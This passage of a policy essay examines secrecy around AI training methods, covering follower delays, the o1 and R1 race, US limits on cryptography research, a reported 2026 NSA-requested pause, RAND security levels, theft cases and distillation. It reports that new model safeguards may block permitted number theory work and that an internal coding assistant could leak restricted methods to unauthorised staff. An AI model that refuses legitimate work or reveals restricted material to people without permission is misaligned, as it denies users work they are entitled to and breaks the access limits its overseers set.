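A small example gives an idea of the size of the delay. Suppose the leader's methods improve threefold a year and a follower copies each one after three months. The follower's methods are then 3^(−3/12), or 76%, as efficient as the leader's. The leader now stops publishing, and the follower needs nine months to work out each new method:

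1. For the first three months nothing changes, because the follower is still absorbing methods from before the secrecy began.
2. For the next six months it gets no new methods.
3. After that it improves threefold a year again, but at only 3^(−9/12), or 44%, of the leader's efficiency.

The leader's speed doesn't change, but a follower with a fixed stock of chips now reaches every milestone six months later than before. If the follower's compute is growing fivefold a year, the delay is about two and a half months, because the missing six months of methods are worth a factor of 1.7 in compute and the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

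Secrecy can also slow the frontier if leading developers used to learn from one another. In an extreme case, four developers of equal size go from sharing everything to sharing nothing, which leaves each with a quarter of the research input it used to draw on. With λ at 0.6, the growth equation gives a new growth rate of 0.25^0.6, or 44%, of the old one. Real developers never shared everything, and methods still spread through job moves, theft and distillation, so the actual effect must be smaller.

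No slowdown from reduced publishing stands out in the data. Most estimates of algorithmic progress for recent years are higher than those for the more open decade before 2023. But research staff and experiment compute have grown very quickly over the same period, and progress might have been faster still if companies had kept publishing.

### How long did o1 stay ahead?

The best-known recent test began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. It also showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. It did not publish the detailed method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, in part for competitive reasons.

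DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after o1's debut. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the debut, it released R1 with open weights and a paper on the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek found that simple automatic rewards for correct answers were enough to produce long, effective reasoning. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar approach at about the same time.

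The method spread even faster once it was public. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues reproduced the basic effect in a small model on simple number puzzles for about $30.

Four months is a poor general estimate of how long a secret lasts. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released o1, so its real head start was longer. In February 2024, DeepSeek had already published the training algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI also showed its competitors what to try by announcing that reinforcement learning worked. A company that kept a method out of both its products and its papers would give no such hint. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation, and if that is true, DeepSeek did not rediscover everything itself. Equal test scores also don't prove that the two companies used the same method.

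Selection also biases the evidence. People discuss o1 because someone matched it, while methods that nobody has rediscovered remain unknown. The large differences in efficiency between developers suggest that some methods stay exclusive for longer than o1's did.

Broader measurements compare closed models, available only through the developer's own service, with open-weight ones. In November 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using a combined capability score, it estimated the average gap at about three months. A January 2026 comparison by country found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These gaps reflect chips, data and money as well as methods, and they are measured between public releases, so they exclude anything companies use only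 internally. Still, gaps this short would be hard to explain if secret methods alone held followers back by years.

### Arguments about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects openness to do mostly good in the short term, because useful tools spread faster, and thinks it would probably speed up AI development somewhat. His main worry is the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. Openness about code and science could bring competitors so close together that none has enough of a lead to take extra time for safety without risking losing the race. Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety techniques and goals, and has more doubts about code, science and capabilities.

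If Bostrom is right, secrecy could improve safety even when it only slows followers. But the leader would have to use its lead to take more care. OpenAI announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, in December 2024, before R1 had even appeared. Bostrom also points out that the value of speed depends on whose welfare counts. People alive today benefit from getting AI early, but someone who weighs all future generations equally has more reason to accept a delay that makes a catastrophe less likely.

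In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. They argue that publication does less harm if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway or could not use it, and more good if defenders can turn it into a protection and get that protection to everyone who needs it. Defenders can often do both in software security, because a company that learns of a flaw can write a fix and send it to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same holds for AI, since no fix sent to users can stop people from believing a convincing fake.

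The Brown students argued that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, but OpenAI did not consider it accurate enough to use on its own. The framework leaves open whether slowing AI progress is itself a reason to withhold research. A more efficient training method may give a criminal little direct help but still bring dangerous models closer.

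Companies can also review each paper before it appears. In 2019 Google said it would consider the potential harms of its AI research before deciding to publish. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposed a fuller system in 2023, in which researchers would complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risks and a board from the company's safety and security teams would judge the answers. Findings the board held back would go into a private archive with a date stamp, so that the researchers could later prove they had made them first, much as Breit's committee had allowed.

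Wasil and colleagues argue for caution mainly because a company can publish a withheld result later but can never take back a published one. They do not expect such policies to change the arrival date of very advanced AI by much. A questionnaire can identify a paper that explains how to produce propaganda, but it is less suited to slowing algorithmic progress. Nearly every useful result in the field makes models more efficient or more capable, so a board trying to slow progress would have to stop most of them.

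### The case for disclosure

A company that keeps its methods secret can also conceal facts that the public needs. Google had promised at an international summit to report on its models' capabilities and risks, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It published a simplified six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that in November 2026 DeepMind researchers were seeking release from their non-disclosure agreements so that they could discuss the risks of AI in public.

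The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants companies to disclose more about automated AI research, meaning AI systems that design, code and test better AI systems. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that such work could speed up progress with little warning, while most of the evidence stays inside the companies. They ask developers to publish what drives AI progress in general, which research tasks AI can do, and how far each company has automated its own research. They would keep this disclosure voluntary, and want laws only for matters such as risk management, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They accept that some recent breakthroughs should stay private.

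They also argue that most frontier developers in America and China probably already know the general technical facts, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. If so, keeping those facts secret does little to slow competitors and mainly prevents governments and academics from learning them. The argument is weaker for methods that only one company knows, and keeping those secret would slow competitors most.

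Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour, have to deal with both kinds of information. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let some of them work inside the companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response, as The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

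Both companies had privately asked for considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require the information a company most wants to protect.

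*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators until they know its systems better. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts. Some laboratories already use a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

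### Could secrecy become a rule?

Secrecy is the easiest of these measures to start, because a company can impose it on its own staff and usually profits from it. It requires no government funding or new law. For the same reason, the leading American companies already withhold most of what would help a competitor, so asking them to publish less would add little.

A stricter policy would have to cover developers that still publish, and no norm limits what they release. The staged release of GPT-2 nearly created one when several groups voluntarily followed OpenAI's example, but two students who disagreed were enough to end it. DeepSeek had the same effect on a larger scale when it published R1's method. Developers of open-weight models have good reasons to keep publishing, because it attracts researchers and customers and lets outsiders improve their software for free.

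A rule could in theory allow companies to release weights while keeping their training methods private. Companies could still build a business on open weights, and followers would still have to rediscover the methods. But someone would have to decide how much a technical report may reveal, and persuade companies in both America and China to accept that limit. Even without a rule, commercial pressure may lead some companies to share less. Alibaba, which built its reputation on open models, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model.

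## Government limits on cryptography research, from the 1970s to December 2026

For half a century, the US government has tried to control what private researchers discover and publish about cryptography, the branch of mathematics concerned with making and breaking secret codes. Until the 1970s, few Americans worked in the field outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The NSA has since tried several times to restrain outsiders, most recently the large AI companies. These disputes are the closest test so far of whether a state can hold back knowledge of algorithms.

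### The legal tools

| Tool | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Inventions in patent applications, including private ones | Anyone who does not apply for a patent |
| Classification | Information that the government owns, controls or pays for | Private research done without government money or secrets |
| Export control | Sending listed goods, software and technical data abroad, or sharing them with foreigners at home | Most published research |
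| "Born secret" rule, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Information on nuclear weapons and the production of their materials, whoever discovers it | Every other subject |

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a defence agency that thinks disclosing an invention would harm national security can have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep it secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

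The born-secret rule goes furthest. A physicist who works out a nuclear bomb design without seeing any government document has created secret information and may not publish it. Congress has never passed such a rule for cryptography or AI.

### A secret that lasted a few years

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they could avoid this. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. With tiny numbers, a slightly more general version works like this:

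1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, along with an exponent, e = 3.
2. The sender wants to send the number 4. She computes 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The recipient keeps a private exponent, d = 7, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. He computes 31^7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

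An eavesdropper who wants to find d has to split n into its prime factors. That is easy for 33, but for a number hundreds of digits long it was far beyond the computers of the time.

GCHQ kept the work secret and made no practical use of it. Ellis's general idea stayed secret for almost seven years, until Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published it in November 1976. Cocks's method stayed secret for less than four years, until Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT made their version, now called RSA, public in 1977. None of them knew about GCHQ's work, which Britain revealed only in 1997.

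IBM kept another secret for longer. In 1974 its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small changes in a message alter its coded form. They kept quiet at the NSA's request, and outsiders did not publish the technique until 1990. Both secrets probably lasted partly because very few people outside intelligence agencies worked on cryptography in the 1970s. Many more people are looking for better AI methods today, and DeepSeek needed only months to match OpenAI's o1.

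### The disputes of 1977 to 1989

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He warned that papers on encryption at its next symposium might break weapons export rules, which also covered technical data on codes. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

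The letter still frightened people. The MIT team stopped mailing copies of its RSA paper for several months. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman to present his students' results himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Hellman did so that October, and nobody prosecuted him.

In April 1978 the government issued two secrecy orders. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. The inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

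The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to reach an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer recommended a voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the agency before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. Authors who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee, but they could publish regardless of its decision. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented.

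Some researchers cooperated for years, but the NSA could not stop those who refused, and it lacked the control over journals that had made Breit's committee effective in 1940. A single leak could also defeat a request. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### Is computer code speech?

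Export controls lasted longer and had more effect, mainly on products. In the 1990s American companies sold foreign customers software with encryption weakened to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break one of these keys in eight days. Some of the weak ciphers remained in internet software for decades, and researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could still exploit them.

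The same rules applied to academic work. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it happens. American courts almost never allow prior restraints. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

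The government replied that it was regulating what code does. Source code can make a computer encrypt messages for a foreign army, and the rules left people free to discuss the underlying ideas or print the code in a book. Bernstein won in the district court, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed with him, two to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and provided no adequate review by a court. But the appeals court withdrew the opinion so more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. The case ended in 2003 without a binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

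In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that licensing private cryptography research under the arms-export rules was unconstitutional, but that a narrower licensing system might be constitutional.

The government is most likely to win a court order against publication when it can point to a potential catastrophe. In 1979 it asked a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge agreed, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the born-secret rule, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment it is created.

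### What AI companies found in 2026

The most recent dispute began when AI models became good at the mathematics behind encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, which are newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers.

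*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google also told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. According to the article, none of the three companies had cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the NSA issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026).

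Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by mid-2027, several years sooner than they intended.

### Did the companies pause their research?

The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that neither company had publicly confirmed or denied the request by the next day. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is "unclear if all did".

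On 6 December, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, dates Google's halt to November. One of the two sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October.

The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. It says the companies currently test models' cryptographic abilities before release, which would fit with a small team continuing the work. It also endorses the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

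On 8 December the NSA said in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

There is therefore good evidence that the request was made. The pause probably happened, but its extent is uncertain because the most detailed account relies on two unnamed people. The NSA's denial does not settle the matter, since an agency could ask for a halt to code-breaking research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general.

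According to the Reuters report, the NSA is also considering lasting restrictions. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in codes. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

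### What a pause gains and what it costs

A pause gives organisations time to replace weak codes before an adversary can break them. How much time depends on how far behind the adversary is. Suppose a Chinese developer keeps working on the problem and repeats what the American companies had achieved when Anthropic reportedly stopped in October 2026:

- If it is 90 days behind, as some estimates cited by one of Reuters' sources suggest, it catches up in January 2027.
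- If it is seven months behind, the average gap since 2023 in Epoch AI's comparison, it catches up in May.
- If it is a year behind, it catches up in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes roughly this guess in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026).

In the seven-month case, Anthropic and OpenAI might finish moving their own systems in time, but many other organisations will need longer. The calculation also holds only if nobody steals the findings. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China might do so. A pause leaves fewer findings to steal.

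Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing dangerous results, but she objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also thinks that neither national borders nor a few AI companies can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many researchers without such a financial interest share her view.

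Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not. Mowshowitz thinks such limits can still help, since a pause could gain between a few months and a year or two. He accepts that defenders would learn less about which codes will fail. Meanwhile, the general ability of AI models keeps growing, so code-breaking could advance very quickly once someone resumes it.

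The government's record gives researchers other reasons to distrust it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. The NSA also secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards agency withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. An agency that sees new weaknesses first could be tempted to use them for spying before letting anyone fix them.

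Anthropic's new safeguards show how hard it is to restrict one branch of mathematics without affecting related ones. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the safeguards may block permitted work in number theory and complexity theory. Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, argues that a tiny share of all users could still include much of his field. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while universities and small firms lose access.

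### Could a government restrict AI training methods in the same way?

Encryption was an easy place to start. Companies earn little from breaking codes, so they lose few sales by pausing that work, and they need safe encryption themselves. Officials can also specify which codes they want to protect. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly accepted the government's authority over this work but called encryption "a little bit of special case".

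More efficient training methods are central to an AI company's business. They include better ways to choose data, divide work among chips and reward correct answers. The same ideas are useful in software that has nothing to do with dangerous AI, so a filter that blocked help with all of them would interrupt a large share of ordinary programming. The NSA has experts who can judge a cryptographic attack, but most people who can tell whether a training method matters work for the AI companies.

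The existing laws also fit AI research poorly. The Invention Secrecy Act does not apply to a method that a company keeps as a trade secret, because the company never has to file a patent application. Classification would cover government-funded projects but little of the companies' own research. Export controls could limit what foreign employees see, but Americans could continue the work. A born-secret rule for AI would need a new law, and its supporters would have to convince judges that an efficiency gain was as dangerous as a bomb design.

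Rules on how companies use their computers might survive a constitutional challenge more easily than rules on publishing, because running a large experiment is not obviously speech. The government could also restrict publishing by requiring security clearances. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, so researchers who sign similar agreements may give up much of their freedom to publish. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who wants clearances for all research that makes AI more capable.

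A broad clearance rule could slow frontier progress directly by keeping people out of the work. If it removed a third of research input, progress would slow by about 22%, according to the growth equation with λ at 0.6. The loss would shrink as the government cleared more staff or as AI systems took over the tasks of those excluded. Foreign developers would be unaffected unless their governments joined an international ban.

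Informal pressure may be more practical than any of these laws. If Reuters is right, three rival companies stopped a line of research without a published order or a new law. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them. Such requests work best when companies depend on the government's goodwill and lose little by agreeing. But companies would lose far more by agreeing to stop improving their training methods.

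A government would also have to want AI to slow down. In its statement of 8 December, the NSA presented its work with the companies as a way for them to develop the technology "at full speed with confidence". Secrecy about nuclear weapons served a similar purpose. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, six years after Congress passed the born-secret rule. A state that controls knowledge of AI methods would probably use that control to slow its rivals while letting its own developers continue.

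## Security against theft and leaks of training methods

A training method that a company leaves out of its papers can still get out through theft, a departing employee or a careless conversation. Someone who learns such an algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished training method or research finding, can use it in every model they train afterwards, whereas copying a model's weights gives them a single model that they can run immediately.

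*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, illustrates the difference between stealing a model and stealing a training method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made language models much better at following instructions. A rival that had learned the technique before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. It would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these could at best sell the secret to someone better equipped.

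### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

Limiting how fast data can leave a company's secure servers protects model weights better than training methods, because weights take up far more space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, copying the whole file out takes more than 18 days, and someone may well notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. A page of text describing a training method takes up about 3,000 bytes and would pass through the same connection in a few thousandths of a second. An employee could also memorize it.

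A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need access to training methods to do their work. The same method may be in code on laptops, in a design document, in slides for managers and in the memories of the people who developed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard a method is to protect: how complex it is, how many people need to know it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorize, but experts who took part in the study thought the transformer's central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

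One paper found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot protect itself by guarding only its largest files. The company also has to guess how long each secret will stay useful. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds them, and these hardly justify expensive protection.

### How methods get out

The RAND study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain a method. The 20 experts consulted for it worried most about people, including staff who take bribes, give in to blackmail or talk too freely at conferences and parties. Several routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, and the experts thought amateurs could use them. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

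| Route | What gets out | What security can do |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by outsiders | Code, documents, sometimes weights | Stop most criminals, but not reliably the best-funded states |
| Copying by an insider | Whatever the person can open | Restrict access and watch for unusual downloads |
| Job moves | What the employee remembers | Keep files from leaving, but not knowledge |
| Conversation | Short ideas, and news of what failed | Reduce it through training and need-to-know rules |
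| Suppliers and shared software | Data that vendors hold, or access to the company's machines | Check vendors and outside code, which takes time |
| Distillation | Some of a model's capability, but not the training method | Detect and block heavy users, at some cost to customers |

Security measures work best against thefts and leaks that require copying files. Protecting files has some value even after the idea itself has spread, because a rival with only a verbal description still has to write the code and find the right settings. Leaks through employees changing jobs are the hardest to prevent. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

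Training methods can also leak through AI systems, which are a newer route. An internal coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal a restricted method to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts a company's defences into five levels by the kind of attacker they would probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep these levels and add measures for protecting training methods. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

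| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
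| 4 | Leading state-backed hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

A compartment is a group of people and systems that share one set of secrets and cannot see those of other groups. At level 2, employees informally share secrets only with colleagues who need to know them. At level 3, the company lists the members of each compartment and enforces the lists with software. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one cannot read the files of another. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

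Companies disclose too little about their security for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the first two levels of measures in place and could start on the third now. Levels 4 and 5 require special buildings and staff vetting that can take years to arrange. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) likewise predicted that stopping the most capable attackers would take years and require far more than leading developers were then doing. Until that work is complete, a determined state can probably obtain a frontier developer's methods.

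### Two cases in court

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to found another. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

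The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would help a rival build a large computing cluster and use it more efficiently. They contained little about how to choose training data or design a model, so the case concerns computing power more than training methods.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that in September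 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal on the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the start-up programme that had invested in it and three related firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

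The other case more directly involves training methods. Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in early 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on every part of its technology. PPC Land reported that xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had uploaded confidential data to his own storage three days before resigning. Li was planning to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he was accused of taking the company's "entire code base". He denies wrongdoing.

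On 2 September 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor. The ban would last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. The order also barred him from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff. The court acted within a week of the lawsuit, but more than five weeks after the alleged upload.

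xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). In a second version, xAI focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques, and wanted what Li knew about them.

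Lin dismissed this version for good in June. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a ruling for xAI could expose them to a lawsuit whenever they did so. OpenAI told the court that Li had never worked there and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's separate suit against Li was still open at that point.

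Neither case establishes that a competitor used a stolen training method. They are also a poor guide to how often methods leak, because both began with copied files, which leave traces that an engineer describing a failed experiment to a friend at another company does not. Courts can punish copying and order people to delete files, but Lin's ruling leaves companies free to hire one another's researchers and ask what they have worked on.

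### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a lagging competitor copy much of what a model does without breaking into the developer's systems. It reveals little about how the developer trained the original model, but it saves the competitor some of the work needed to match it.

In July 2026 companies publicly disagreed about whether governments should act against distillation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter supporting open-weight models, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories defend distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. OpenAI signed later, although it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter's date, it published a position in which Dario Amodei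 called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

The letter defends a technique and Amodei objects to its use on a huge scale, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. A rule would have difficulty separating the technique from its use on that scale. A customer who buys a million answers to test a product may look much like one who is training a competing model, especially if the latter spreads requests over many accounts.

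Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, doubts that a company can prevent distillation without making its product less useful (Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). When OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, for example, paying users could not check it either. Identity checks and usage limits would also inconvenience honest customers. These measures can slow companies that copy leading models, but they don't slow the development of the leading models themselves. To rule out distillation entirely, a company would have to stop selling access to its best model.

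### How much security slows followers

Security determines how long secrecy delays followers. In the earlier example, the leader's secrecy lengthened a follower's wait for each method from three months to nine, assuming nothing leaked. If half the methods still leak after three months, the average wait falls to six months, which halves the extra delay.

An average may understate the damage from a leak, because some methods are worth far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to two changes. If future progress is equally concentrated, a company could lose most of its advantage through one conversation, even if it protected hundreds of small improvements. Those two changes also helped most at large scale, so a leak of similar changes would help a rival with many chips more than a rival with few.

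### How much security slows the developer's own research

Strict security also makes research harder for the company that adopts it. Brundage points out that when a company divides information into compartments, fewer people look at each problem, which may slow progress. Researchers may repeat an experiment that already failed in another compartment, or miss a connection between two results. New staff may wait months for vetting. If the rules become too unpleasant, some people will leave and take what they know to a competitor.

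There is no good estimate of the total cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable limits on daily work at level 3 and a fundamental change in how companies operate at levels 4 and 5, but they do not estimate how much this would slow companies down. Their experts mostly agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense. Those with a background in intelligence considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted this.

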